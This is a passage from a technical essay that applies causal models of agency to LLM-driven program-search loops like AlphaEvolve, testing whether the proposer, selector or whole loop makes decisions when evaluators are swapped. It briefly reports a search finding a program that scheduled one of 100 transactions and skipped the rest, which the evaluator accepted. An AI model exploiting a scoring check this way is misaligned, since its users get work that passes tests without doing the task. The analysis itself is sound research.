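Comparing a constant evaluator with the original one would be a mistake for the second condition, because the distance of 0.375 between their distributions reflects the difference between programs affecting their scores and not affecting them.

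An evaluator that ignores the program and generates a random number also removes the effect of P on S, and Kenton and colleagues' definition of a structural mechanism intervention covers this case. The selector then returns each program with probability 1/4, as it did with constant scores. Suppose instead that the selector broke ties alphabetically and program 0 came first. It would return program 0 with probability 37/64 under constant scores, but still 1/4 under random scores. The loop would then fail the second condition because of its tie-breaking rule, even though it handled real differences in score as before. Breaking ties at random, or in favour of the earliest draw, avoids the problem.

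### How the test can miss a decision

Many engineers would want a search to return only programs that meet a minimum standard. Suppose the selector returns nothing unless the best score is at least 2. With the original evaluator, the loop returns nothing in one run out of eight. If every program scores 0, it always returns nothing, and if every program scores 3, it always returns a program. The distance between these two cases is 1, even though the program doesn't affect its score in either. The edge S̃ → P̃ is no longer terminal, and Algorithm 2 labels P as a chance node.

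This verdict is hard to accept, because a minimum standard does not make the loop less responsive to what its programs achieve. The verdict arises because the selector contains a fixed number that the experimenter did not change along with the evaluator. One fix is to treat "nothing" as a fifth possible value of P and have the evaluator score it too. If the original evaluator gives "nothing" a score of 1.5, the loop behaves as it did before. A constant evaluator now gives "nothing" the same score as every program, so if the selector breaks ties at random among the three draws and "nothing", the result is the same for every constant.

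An experiment can also miss a decision when the proposer is limited. Suppose the proposer never writes program 3 and draws only from the other three. The loop then returns program 2 with probability 19/27, program 1 with probability 7/27 and program 0 with probability 1/27. If a new evaluator moves program 3 from best to worst and leaves the other scores alone, the loop's output distribution stays the same. An experimenter who tried only this swap would find no response, but reversing all the scores would produce a distance of 0.67 between the output distributions. If the proposer could write only one program, no swap would have any effect.

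Language models may have limits of this kind. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used program search to find rules for discarding data that a language model holds in memory. It concludes that the search refines its starting programs and does not discover very different families of programs by itself. If the best programs under a new evaluator are very different from the starting programs, the search may never find them.

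Some swaps should have no effect even on a perfect optimiser. Multiplying every score by ten, for example, doesn't change which program is best. For a null result to be evidence that the loop makes no decision, the new evaluator must favour different programs, the proposer must be able to write them, and the loop must have time to find them. These requirements correspond to Kenton and colleagues' conditions that an intervention must change the best policy and give the system a chance to respond.

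### Before, during and after the run

An engineer can replace the evaluator before, during or after a run. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *pre-policy* interventions, which agents know about when they choose their policies, from *post-policy* interventions, which they do not.

In the example, workers decide whether to go to university, and a firm's hiring system sees only whether an applicant has a degree. A degree can be a sign that someone is hard-working. If someone secretly sends a worker to university, the hiring system's rule stays the same. If the firm knows that a lottery now decides who gets a degree, a degree gives no information about the worker, and the best rule is to offer everyone a job.

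In a mechanised model, pre-policy interventions change mechanism variables and post-policy interventions change object-level variables. Replacing the evaluator before a search is pre-policy because the loop uses the new scores to select programs. Replacing it after the search is post-policy because it changes only the score of a program the loop has already returned.

Hammond and colleagues add that the difference depends on what agents know, not on the order of events. For example, an engineer might edit the evaluator's file before a run without realising that the loop will use an older copy. The edit came first, but it is post-policy because the loop never receives the new scores.

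A swap partway through a run falls between the two. If the engineer in the best-of-three example reverses the evaluator after the first draw, and the loop keeps the score already stored, each of the three draws is equally likely to end up with the highest stored score. The original evaluator therefore scored the winner one time in three, and the reversed evaluator two times in three.

| When the evaluator reverses | Chance of returning programs 3, 2, 1 and 0, in 64ths | Distance from no swap | Average score under the reversed evaluator |
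|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 37, 19, 7, 1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Before the run | 1, 7, 19, 37 | 0.75 | 2.44 |
| After the first draw | 13, 11, 15, 25 | 0.50 | 1.81 |
| After the second draw | 25, 15, 11, 13 | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| After the run | 37, 19, 7, 1 | 0 | 0.56 |

Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extended the theory to interventions that only some agents know about. They call an intervention *visible* to an agent if the agent can adapt its policy to it. Their method orders the interventions and fixes each agent's policy once no later intervention is visible to that agent. They do not discuss a change that is visible to only part of a process, but the same approach works if the scoring before the swap and the scoring after it count as separate stages. The old scores are then fixed, and only the later stage can adapt.

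They also point out that the order of interventions matters. In the example, switching from the original evaluator to the reversed one after the first draw makes program 0 the most likely result, while switching in the other direction makes program 3 the most likely.

Old scores can persist in real systems too. In *AdaEvolve* (2026), the evaluator runs only once on each new program. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) stores each program's scores and feedback and includes them in later prompts, so outdated scores can also reach the language model.

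The two evaluators may use different scales. Lin and colleagues' first scoring function, which measured only ranking quality, could not exceed 1, while their second gave the starting program a score of 1 and better programs higher scores. If an engineer switched from the second to the first during a run, no new program could beat a stored program with a score above 1. A loop that returned the program with the highest stored score would then return an old program, however long it ran.

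The engineer can avoid this by rescoring all the stored programs with the new evaluator. In the best-of-three example, this gives the same result as a swap before the run. In a real search, it would remove the outdated scores, but the stored programs would still descend from ones the old evaluator favoured, so the cleanest test is to start a new search with an empty database.

### The touching cylinders

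Georgiev and colleagues describe a case where the form of the scoring function mattered even though the best possible result was the same. The problem is whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. Two such cylinders touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to minimise the sum of (2 − d)² over all pairs of cylinders, where d is the distance between the two axes. This sum is 0 only if every pair touches.

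They could instead have counted the touching cylinders and rejected any arrangement that broke the rules, but they say the continuous score was faster and more successful. With it, AlphaEvolve reached a sum of around 10⁻²³ in two hours. They report no results for the count, so we don't know how much worse it was.

Seven cylinders form 21 pairs. If every pair of axes is 2.001 apart, no cylinders touch and the count is 0, just as it would be if they were all far apart. The count is effectively constant over most arrangements. The sum of squared deviations from 2 is only 0.000021, so a selector can identify the arrangement as nearly right. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025), which also used AlphaEvolve, reports that the quality of the scoring function largely determines what the system can discover. It describes a scoring function as smooth if the score changes gradually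 as a structure moves away from the boundary of what the rules allow.

A perfect optimiser would find seven touching cylinders with either score. A real loop could return different programs because one score is easier to improve gradually, even though the same arrangement is best under both. A change in the returned program is therefore weaker evidence of a change in goal than it first appears. Grading the programs from both searches with both evaluators helps distinguish the two explanations. If the evaluators favour different programs and the loop can find them, each search's programs should outscore the other's on the evaluator used to select them. If one score is just harder to search with, the programs found with it may do worse on both evaluators.

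AlphaEvolve could not reduce the sum below 0.003 with eight cylinders, and Georgiev and colleagues took this as a hint that seven was the maximum. *Mutually touching cylinders* (Kitamura, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that it is. No change to the proposer, selector or scoring function could have produced eight touching cylinders of equal radius, so the failure to find them is not evidence about how well the loop responds to its score.

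### Running the experiment on a real loop

Kenton and colleagues expected their method to be most practical where experiments are easy to run, as in software. An engineer can often replace a scoring function by editing one line, whereas an economist cannot easily change how every customer responds to prices. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) prints an evaluator that returns five measurements and a combined score. Only the combined score affects selection, and it is set equal to one of the five, a measure of how well two ways of grouping data agree. An experimenter could set the combined score to another measurement, and the log would still record all five.

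Whether the experiment is practical depends on the evaluator. For one simple problem in Georgiev and colleagues' study, many runs with a cheap language model cost only a few dollars. The experiment would be impractical with an evaluator that takes 100 hours to grade one program.

A full test needs more than two evaluators:

| Evaluator | What it tests | Expected result if the returned program is a decision |
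|---|---|---|
| Original | Starting point for comparison | – |
| One that favours different programs | First condition | Returned programs change |
| Original score multiplied by ten | Response to the size of the numbers | No change from the original |
| Constant, low and high | Second condition | No difference between the two |
| Random numbers | Second condition | No difference from the constants |

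The first three evaluators should use the same correctness tests. The constant and random evaluators must omit those tests, because otherwise a program could still affect its score by failing them.

Only the scoring function should change, while the language model, starting programs, selection rule and number of proposals stay the same. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) is a useful example of this kind of control, although it varied the search method and kept the evaluator fixed. It compared seven ways of writing control programs for mobile networks. Each used the same language model, task prompt and final selection rule, and had ten runs of 64 proposals.

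The instructions in the prompt should also stay the same, since the hint about Nikodym sets changed AlphaEvolve's results without any change to the evaluator. A neutral label such as "score" avoids revealing what each evaluator measures. The numbers themselves are harder to neutralize, because a language model told that every program scored 0 might try bolder changes than one told that every program scored 3. The loop would then fail the second condition. Running the experiment with and without scores in the prompt would show whether this happens.

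#### How many runs

One run per evaluator is not enough to tell whether swapping the evaluator changes which program the loop returns. In the best-of-three example, two runs return different programs 57% of the time even with the same evaluator, and return the same program 8% of the time with opposite evaluators.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, measured how much results vary in real systems. They ran three search methods on each of five tasks, 40 independent times per combination and for 200 rounds per run, with the same language model, objective and evaluator across methods. On a task about the cost of transferring data, one method had the lowest expected score from a single run but the highest expected score from the best of 40.

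Some outcomes are also rare. On a task about scheduling 100 transactions, two of one method's 40 runs found a program that scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99, and the evaluator accepted it. If 5% of runs produce such a program, an experimenter who does ten runs has about a 40% chance of seeing one. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* recommends at least three runs for claims that a search has moved to a different family of programs, but estimating P̃ takes many more. Doing 40 runs for each of the six evaluators in the table, counting the two constants separately, would take 240 in total.

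#### What to compare

The source code of the returned programs is a poor basis for comparison. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) studied 36 cases where a search had found a new best program, and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times in each case. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically recovered about 76% of the original score. Two searches with the same evaluator could therefore look completely different in a word-for-word comparison of their code.

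It is better to compare what the programs do. The experimenter can score every returned program with both the original evaluator and the one that favours different programs, and take any other useful measurements. In the best-of-three example, each set of programs would average 2.44 on the evaluator that selected it and 0.56 on the other.

To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the experimenter can pool the results, shuffle the labels that record which evaluator each run used, and recalculate the difference. After this is repeated thousands of times, the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one estimates how often chance alone would produce it.

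*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared its guided search with one that kept all the rules about which programs were allowed but replaced the scoring with random choices. Of the 213 programs from the guided search, 45% were more than 70% accurate, compared with one of the 64 from the random search. This shows that the scores affected the result. The second condition also requires a comparison between two searches in which the scores carry no information.

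That comparison can't prove the difference is exactly zero, so the experimenter should decide beforehand how small a difference between the constant evaluators would count as no response, and do enough runs to detect anything larger. If the difference exceeds that limit, the likely causes are a minimum score, a tie-breaking rule or the numbers in the prompt.

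## Which part of the loop makes the decision

The two-variable model represents the whole search as one distribution over returned programs, so it can't show which component responded when the evaluator changed. A four-variable model separates the components. Its variables are the set of candidate programs C, their scores S, the returned program P and a final judgment J of that program.

C has arrows into S and P, because the evaluator runs the candidates and the selector returns one of them. S has an arrow into P, because the selector uses the scores. P has an arrow into J. Each variable has its own mechanism, shown here for the example loop, which returns the best of three draws from programs 0, 1, 2 and 3.

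| Mechanism | What it is in a search loop | In the best-of-three example |
|---|---|---|
| C̃ | The proposer's rule for writing candidates | Draw three programs uniformly at random |
| S̃ | The code that scores candidates during the search | Program k scores k |
| P̃ | The selection rule | Return the draw with the highest score, choosing at random if there is a tie |
| J̃ | The code that judges the returned program | Program k scores k |

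### A loop with no agent

Suppose the loop has a single round, the language model's weights are frozen and the selection rule is fixed. An experimenter has to examine the selection rule, not the program it returns, to find out whether P̃ responds to S̃.

Say the three draws are programs 0, 2 and 3. The original evaluator scores them 0, 2 and 3, and the selector returns program 3. The reversed evaluator scores them 3, 1 and 0, and the selector returns program 0. If the experimenter overwrites the reversed scores with 0, 2 and 3, the selector returns program 3 again. The selector follows the same rule in all three cases, returning the draw with the highest score.

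The proposer's rule doesn't respond either, because the proposer writes the candidates before any scores exist. Algorithm 1 compares 56 ordered pairs of variables in this model and finds eight edges. Four are the arrows between object-level variables, and the other four each run from a mechanism to its own variable. No edge connects two mechanisms, so there is no terminal edge, and Algorithm 2 labels all four object-level variables as chance nodes.

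Kenton and colleagues give an example in which X causes Y, Y causes Z and nothing adapts. Their algorithms find no agents in it and return an ordinary causal graph. They don't apply the example to program search, but a single round of a frozen loop has the same form.

In Hammond and colleagues' models, a change to one mechanism affects a decision rule through the process by which an agent selects that rule. The frozen loop has no such process for its selection rule, because an engineer wrote the rule before the run and it stays fixed.

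### Scores as information and scores as consequences

In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because water makes his grass green. If his lawn had a type of grass that needed less water, he would change his watering habits, because watering would have a different effect. We can extend their example by supposing that he waters whenever a moisture meter shows that the soil is dry. If the meter develops a fault, he will water on different days but follow the same rule, because the fault changes his information and not what watering achieves.

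The selector reads S before it acts, so changing S̃ changes the information it has, while changing J̃ changes the consequences of its choice. The table shows what happens when an experimenter reverses S̃ and J̃ separately. The last column is for a hypothetical selector that can read the candidates, has information about how J̃ works, and returns the candidate that will do best under J̃.

| Scores during the search | Final judgment | Program returned most often by the fixed selector | Average J, fixed selector | Average J, adaptive selector |
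|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| Reversed | Original | 0 | 0.56 | 2.44 |
| Original | Reversed | 3 | 0.56 | 2.44 |
| Reversed | Reversed | 0 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

The fixed selector does well only when the two pieces of code agree. In the third row, it keeps returning program 3, which now gets the worst judgment, much as an installed thermostat keeps running a heater that has started to cool the room. The adaptive selector changes its rule when J̃ changes. It also stops responding to J̃ if the returned program has no effect on the judgment, provided it doesn't switch between equally good rules without a reason. These two behaviors make the edge J̃ → P̃ terminal, so Algorithm 2 labels P as a decision and J as a utility.

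The adaptive selector does not respond to S̃, because it can compute the judgment from the candidates alone. A selector that received only a list of scores would need to take S̃ into account, since S̃ determines whether a high score indicates a good candidate. Kenton and colleagues test for this dependence using *strategic relevance*, a criterion from earlier work by Daphne Koller and Brian Milch. A variable's mechanism is relevant to a decision if information about the mechanism could still help predict the decision-maker's utility, given the decision's inputs and the choice made.

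In a single round, the scores can inform the selector's choice, but S would not be a utility even if the selector saw only scores. The first condition for a terminal edge requires the experimenter to cut S off from its children, which include the selector's choice. To do that, the experimenter has to install a selection rule that ignores scores, and a rule fixed this way can't respond to anything.

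### One swap, two interventions

The two-variable model gave a different answer because it uses one score both to rank candidates and to report how good the final program is. Engineers usually have one evaluator file for both purposes, so replacing it changes S̃ and J̃ together, which is two interventions in the four-variable model.

Reversing J̃ and S̃ separately shows that the response comes from S̃. Reversing J̃ alone leaves the distribution of returned programs unchanged, while reversing S̃, with or without J̃, shifts it by a total variation distance of 0.75. The whole effect passes along the object-level arrow from S to P. The two-variable model has no such arrow, so the effect appears there as a change in the mechanism of P. In that model, the mechanism of P is the overall distribution of returned programs, whereas in the four-variable model it is only the selection rule.

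In many searches, J adds no information beyond S. Georgiev and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's evaluator as deterministic code, so running it again on the returned program repeats the stored score. J adds information when researchers judge the final program in some other way. For example, Peng and colleagues compared final programs on hidden and unseen instances of their design tasks. Changing those instances after the search finished could not have affected which programs it returned.

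Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include a variable only if it is clear how to measure and intervene on it. S and J meet this standard as long as an engineer can copy the evaluator file and edit one copy. The remaining question is whether a model that does not separate them is a mistake or a legitimate simplification.

### Actors, critics and simpler models

Kenton and colleagues faced a similar question about *actor-critic* systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. A critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and an actor chooses an action. The action affects the state of the environment, which determines the reward.

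Q is the critic's list of predictions, and A is the action. The actor tries to maximise Y = Q(A), the predicted reward for the action it takes. The critic tries to maximise W = −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward, so it does best when its prediction is accurate.

If someone changes how actions affect the state, the critic has to change its predictions to keep them accurate. The actor responds only to those predictions, so if the critic's rule is held fixed, changing the environment doesn't change which action has the highest predicted reward. The algorithms therefore find two agents, one that chooses A to increase Y and another that chooses Q to increase W.

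Neither agent has the actual reward as its utility, yet the system as a whole seems to pursue it. Kenton and colleagues also draw a simpler graph that leaves out Q, Y and W and has one agent, which chooses A to increase R. They call this graph accurate but less detailed, though they don't prove its accuracy.

The proof is in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026). In its framework, each variable in a simple model stands for one or more variables in a detailed model. The modeller specifies which interventions on the detailed model's mechanisms correspond to interventions on the simple model's mechanisms. The simple model is a valid *abstraction* if corresponding interventions always give the same distribution of outcomes in both models.

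Their version has two actions and two states. Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 leads there with probability 0.8, while the chance of a reward is 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. An accurate critic predicts

- for action 0: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26;
- for action 1: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74.

The actor chooses action 1. If the two states swap their chances of a reward, the predictions also swap, and the actor chooses action 0. A single agent that maximised the actual reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues show that this holds for any values of the four probabilities.

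An evaluator resembles a critic, and a selector resembles an actor. But a critic learns from the reward, whereas a fixed evaluator learns nothing from J. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), for example, AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function that a user supplies. If an engineer reversed J̃ in the best-of-three example, the average judgment would fall to 0.56 and stay there with a fixed evaluator. A critic trained to predict J would learn to reverse its scores too, so the unchanged selector would then return program 0 most often and the average would recover to 2.44.

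The actor-critic model and the search loop also differ in how they use evaluations. In the actor-critic model, the critic's predictions shape the actor's rule, so the actor's mechanism responds to them. In a search loop, the scores are only inputs to a fixed selection rule, so the selector's mechanism doesn't respond to anything.

Getting such details wrong can lead to false conclusions about what a system is trying to do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that an apparently reasonable graph of an actor-critic system shows the critic as the only agent. A standard analysis of that graph implies that the system is not trying to influence its environment or its reward. Kenton and colleagues think this conclusion is false and results from leaving the actor's decision out of the graph.

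#### An agent made of fixed parts

The actor-critic system has two agents in the detailed model and one in the simple model, while the search loop goes from none to one. Zachary Kenton, discussing the paper online, expected that simplifying a model could change the number of agents but not whether there were any, though he said he had no results on this. The search loop is a counterexample if the two-variable model is a valid abstraction.

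The two-variable model is valid under Jørgensen and colleagues' definition as long as S and J use the same evaluator. Suppose the proposer lists all four programs every time, so the selector always returns the best one. The score in the two-variable model stands for both S and J, and any swap must install the same evaluator in both places. The only intervention allowed on the selector is to replace it with a lottery that ignores the candidates and scores. Under all these interventions, the two models give the same returned program and the same judgment of it.

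In the two-variable model, the returned program is always the one with the highest score. That makes P a *non-trivial agent* in their terms, meaning that its rule is always a best response for some utility and its behaviour changes in at least one case. They require this change because any rule is a best response for a utility that never varies.

This conflicts with their own Proposition 16. By that proposition, a variable in a strong abstraction (an abstraction that can reproduce every intervention in the simple model) can't be a non-trivial agent if the detailed mechanisms behind the variable are fixed and the translation of its parents loses no information. Both conditions hold here, because the only detailed mechanism behind P is the fixed selection rule, and P has no parents in the two-variable model.

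The proof assumes that a fixed selection rule gives a fixed distribution of returned programs. That is true only if nothing else in the detailed model affects P, but in the search loop S does. The proposition therefore also needs a condition that excludes inputs to P from variables that the simple model places elsewhere. The problem disappears if the modeller groups S with P instead of with J. A swap then changes only J̃, the returned program doesn't change, and there is no agent.

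The two-variable model is therefore a reasonable simplification for an engineer who will always use one evaluator for both purposes, but it gives wrong predictions for anyone who might change only the final test.

### Adding more rounds

Real search loops run for many rounds, and scores from earlier rounds influence new candidates. How this affects the verdict depends on whether those scores count as inputs to the proposer's rule or as part of the rule.

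This example uses a loop with two rounds and the same four programs. In round 1, the proposer draws two programs uniformly at random. In round 2, it writes two more. For each, it repeats the higher-scoring program from round 1 half the time, and otherwise draws from all four programs again. If the two programs from round 1 tie, it picks which one to repeat at random.

The better of the two programs from round 1 is program 3 with probability 7/16, program 2 with 5/16, program 1 with 3/16 and program 0 with 1/16. Averaging these probabilities with those of a uniform draw gives the distribution for each candidate in round 2, which is 11/32, 9/32, 7/32 and 5/32 in the same order. Reversing the evaluator's ranking reverses these probabilities, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.25.

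If old scores are inputs, the graph has arrows from the first round's candidate C₁ and score S₁ into the second round's candidate C₂. The mechanism of C₂ is the instruction to repeat the better program half the time, which is the same under both evaluators. Changing the evaluator changes the candidates, but no mechanism responds to another, so the algorithms still find no agent. Adding more rounds of this kind never produces one, however strongly the scores influence later programs.

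#### Merging the rounds

Kenton and colleagues treat old results differently in an appendix about *bandit algorithms*, which repeatedly choose among several options, get a reward each time and use the results to choose better. Their derivation turns two rounds of such an algorithm into a single choice X and reward U, and the same steps work for the search loop.

1. **Put the old results into the rule.** Let C̃₂ be the chances of each program in round 2, given what happened in round 1. If round 1 produced programs 1 and 2 with scores 1 and 2, then C̃₂ gives program 2 a chance of 5/8 and each of the others 1/8. The arrows from C₁ and S₁ now lead into C̃₂ instead of C₂.
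2. **Remove the first round's variables.** The graph now has arrows from object-level variables to a mechanism, which Algorithm 1 would reject. Averaging over all the possible values of C₁ and S₁ removes them. The path from S̃₁ through S₁ to C̃₂ becomes a direct edge, S̃₁ → C̃₂.
3. **Merge the mechanisms.** Combine S̃₁ and S̃₂ into one mechanism S̃, and C̃₁ and C̃₂ into one mechanism C̃. Intervening on a merged mechanism sets it in both rounds. Observing C̃ means observing the chances in round 2.
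4. **Read off the graph.** What remains is C → S, with a mechanism edge S̃ → C̃.

The edge meets the first condition for being terminal because S has no children in the merged graph and reversing S̃ still changes C̃. It also meets the second condition. Whether every program scores 0 or every program scores 3, the two programs from round 1 tie, so each of the four programs is equally likely in round 2 and C̃ doesn't respond. The edge is therefore terminal, and Algorithm 2 labels the candidates as a decision and their scores as a utility.

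Putting P and J back does not change this. The proposals respond to S̃ even if the selector ignores the scores at the end, so C remains a decision. P and J remain chance nodes because the selection rule is fixed and nothing responds to J̃.

The response also grows with the number of rounds. If the proposer always has access to the best program so far, that program will eventually be program 3 in almost every run. Program 3's chance in the next round then approaches 5/8, and the distance between the two evaluators' results approaches 0.5.

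#### What the merging assumes

The second condition holds only because the merged intervention affects both rounds. Suppose the scores depended on the programs in round 1 but not in round 2. Reversing the scores in round 1 would still change the proposals in round 2, even though those proposals no longer affected their scores. The loop would look like the mouse that heads for the more likely square out of habit. Merging the interventions rules out this case by assuming that the evaluator is the same throughout the run.

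Whether the first condition holds depends on where the causal model stops. In a longer run, the scores from round 2 would appear in the prompts for round 3. If those prompts counted as effects of the scores, the experimenter would have to remove the scores from them, and the proposals would stop responding to the scores. The derivation instead treats the prompts as the way the loop learns. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how fast an agent adapts by intervening on mechanisms at different timescales, and the choice here is also one of timescale. A frozen language model applies the same rule to every prompt, but the distribution of its proposals adapts over a run.

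There is a good argument for treating the database as part of the rule. A bandit algorithm's code is also fixed, and only its stored record of rewards changes. If that record is part of the bandit's policy, then a search loop's stored programs and scores seem to be part of the loop's policy too.

The comparison is less exact about the loop's objective. A bandit algorithm is usually designed to earn a high total reward, so every poor choice lowers its result. A search needs only one excellent program, and a hundred failures on the way may not matter. The toy proposer draws half of its candidates at random, which would be wasteful for a bandit algorithm that had already identified the best option. In the search, these random draws are the only source of programs that round 1 did not contain. The label "utility" on S means only that the proposals adapt to the scores, so it does not imply that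 the loop's objective is for every candidate to score well.

### The case for each answer

#### The selector

In ordinary language, deciding means choosing among options, and the selector does this. In a single round, the returned program depends on the scores only because the selector uses them. If the selector picked a candidate at random, replacing the evaluator would not affect the result.

The causal definition, though, also requires that the selector would choose differently if its choices had different consequences, and the fixed selector would not. P becomes a decision only with something like the adaptive selector, which uses information about how the final judgment works. Most search loops have no such component and rely on engineers to make the scores agree with what ultimately matters.

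#### The proposer

The proposer is a better candidate for the part that makes the decision, because it writes every new program and its output is labeled as the decision in the merged model. The selector can only return programs that the proposer has written. Peng and colleagues' proposer is a particularly strong candidate because it runs its own experiments.

However, the label applies to C, and C̃ includes the stored programs, their scores and the rule for choosing which ones the proposer sees, as well as the language model. The toy proposer has no language model, and its candidates still meet both conditions. If the loop erased its database after each round, a frozen language model would produce the same distribution of programs under every evaluator. The case for applying the label to the language model itself would be stronger if its weights changed during the search.

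#### Nothing

Every component follows a fixed rule, and the most detailed graph contains no adaptation. This answer agrees with what Kenton and colleagues say about installed thermostats and about frozen policies in general. Unlike the two-variable model, it also distinguishes a change in output from a change in rule.

The same reasoning also rules out systems that they accept as agents. A reinforcement learning process updates a policy by a fixed formula. A modeller could represent the policy's weights as object-level variables, with past rewards as inputs to the formula. No mechanism would then respond to any other, and the training process would no longer count as an agent. The same would happen to the bandit. "Nothing decides" is correct for the detailed graph, but enough detail gives that answer for almost any learning program, so it is hardly specific to search loops.

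#### The whole loop

The remaining possibility is that the components make the decision together. The merged model supports this because it adapts only if the proposer can write different programs, the evaluator can tell them apart and the database carries the results forward. The two-variable verdict also supports it, but only while S and J change together. MacDermott and colleagues mention Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A search loop that keeps its better programs and modifies them is closest to the evolutionary kind.

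Several components can share a score and still be separate agents. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Each gets two points if both choose 1, one point if both choose 0, and none if their choices differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would choose 1 for both.

Whether a system behaves like an agent depends on how its parts combine. In a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' preferences about pollution and predicted the result by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, this gave 89% less error when the countries followed the median vote and 9% more when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. The citizens were the same in both cases, so the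 difference came from the voting rule.

Of the four answers, the whole loop best fits Kenton and colleagues' treatment of bandits and training processes. On that reading, the decision is which candidates to write next, and the loop makes it using a proposer and a database, neither of which could adapt alone. The selector's final choice is only the last step of the run.

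## Language models that are told the score or trained on it

A frozen language model that learns about the evaluator only from stored scores can adapt only together with the database that holds them. Other proposers read the evaluator's code, train on the scores during the search, or test programs themselves. In such cases, the language model may pass the causal test on its own. Kenton and colleagues do not discuss these designs.

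### A model that sees earlier programs and scores

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposer in a system like AlphaEvolve as a policy that takes as input a description of the problem, an earlier program, and notes on past attempts. Experience with the problem improves only these inputs.

A search can be very productive even when its proposer is frozen. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns meeting only in ones. Gemini and Claude models wrote programs that build such grids. The search settled the maximum for three grid sizes for the first time, at about $15 to $30 per size. "Reinforced" in the title refers to a reward designed for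 this problem, and none of the models were trained during the search.

Their scoring rule gives each 1 in the grid four points if the total number of 1s beats the current record, two points if it ties the record, and one point otherwise. A program that builds a grid with 110 1s therefore scores about 440 while the record is 109, but only 110 once the record passes 110. The rule itself stays the same, since the record is one of its inputs. The mix of language models also changed between phases, but on a fixed schedule and not in response to the scores. Because the search had one objective throughout, its results can't show whether the proposals would have adapted to a different one.

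Comparisons with simpler methods show that some results depend little on giving the model scores. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* tested two such methods. The first asks a language model for many programs independently and keeps the best. The second works in generations and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of score. On nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each, the first method matched or beat the purpose-built system ShinkaEvolve on four, and the second did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so some of these results could be due to luck.

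With independent sampling, every program comes from the same distribution, and the evaluator affects only which program the selector picks. A high final score is weak evidence that the proposals adapted to the scores, since a proposer that can't respond to scores often does about as well.

Another reason for caution is that much of the late improvement in some mathematical searches could have come from a method with no language model. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* took programs from the middle of these searches and used a standard optimisation method to tune only their numerical constants, with 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program was at least as good as the best one from the full search. In one geometry problem, 100 rounds of search reached a score of 0.521, while tuning one of the intermediate programs reached 0.886.

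The same study found that, in a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the search added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share rose over time in 118 of 121 runs. The pattern fits a proposer whose only memory is its prompt, since a frozen model has no record that the search tried and deleted a line unless the prompt includes that information.

Georgiev and colleagues changed the proposer and kept the evaluator the same. They compared a cheap language model with one that cost roughly 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. On a problem about how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, runs with the cheap model needed about twice as many calls. On the harder problem of Nikodym sets, the cheap model did not find the most elaborate constructions. But runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse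 than runs that occasionally used a cheap one, perhaps because the cheap model added variety.

In the causal graph, switching models is an intervention on C̃, the proposer's rule. These comparisons confirm that C̃ affects the candidates. The proposer is an agent only if C̃ also responds to S̃, and testing that requires changing the evaluator.

### A model that reads the evaluator

A prompt can also describe the evaluator or include its code. Let T be the text of the first-round prompt, with an arrow from T into C. Its mechanism T̃ is whatever determines the text, such as a template, a script or an engineer.

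There is no direct arrow from S̃ to T, because T̃ is T's only mechanism. Before any scores exist, the evaluator can affect the candidates only along the path S̃ → T̃ → T → C. The new evaluator changes the rule that fixes the prompt, that rule produces new text, and the language model generates candidates from it. In later rounds, scores can also enter the prompt along object-level arrows.

#### Copied prompts and written prompts

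If a script copies the evaluator's file into every prompt, the edge S̃ → T̃ exists, and T is a decision if that edge is terminal. The first condition for a terminal edge holds, because the script copies changes to the evaluator's code into the prompt even if nothing uses the scores.

To test the second condition, the experimenter has to remove the prompt's effect on the candidates, for example by replacing the language model with a lottery that ignores the prompt. The script still copies the new code, so T̃ still responds to S̃. The edge is therefore not terminal, and the copied prompt is not a decision.

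An engineer who writes the prompt to get better scores may rewrite it when the evaluator changes. For example, if a new evaluator penalises token use, the engineer might ask the model for programs that use fewer tokens. The engineer would have no reason to rewrite the prompt if they knew that it didn't affect the proposer's output. When the engineer cares about the score, the edge S̃ → T̃ is terminal, so Algorithm 2 labels the prompt as a decision and the score as a utility. If the engineer instead cares about the final judgment J, the terminal edge comes from J̃.

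Instructions can also pass this test when no human wrote them. Suppose AlphaEvolve evolves its instructions and keeps the ones that lead to high-scoring programs. If the model ignored the instructions, each would be equally likely to be followed by a high-scoring program under any evaluator. The surviving instructions would then not depend on the evaluator, so the second condition would hold.

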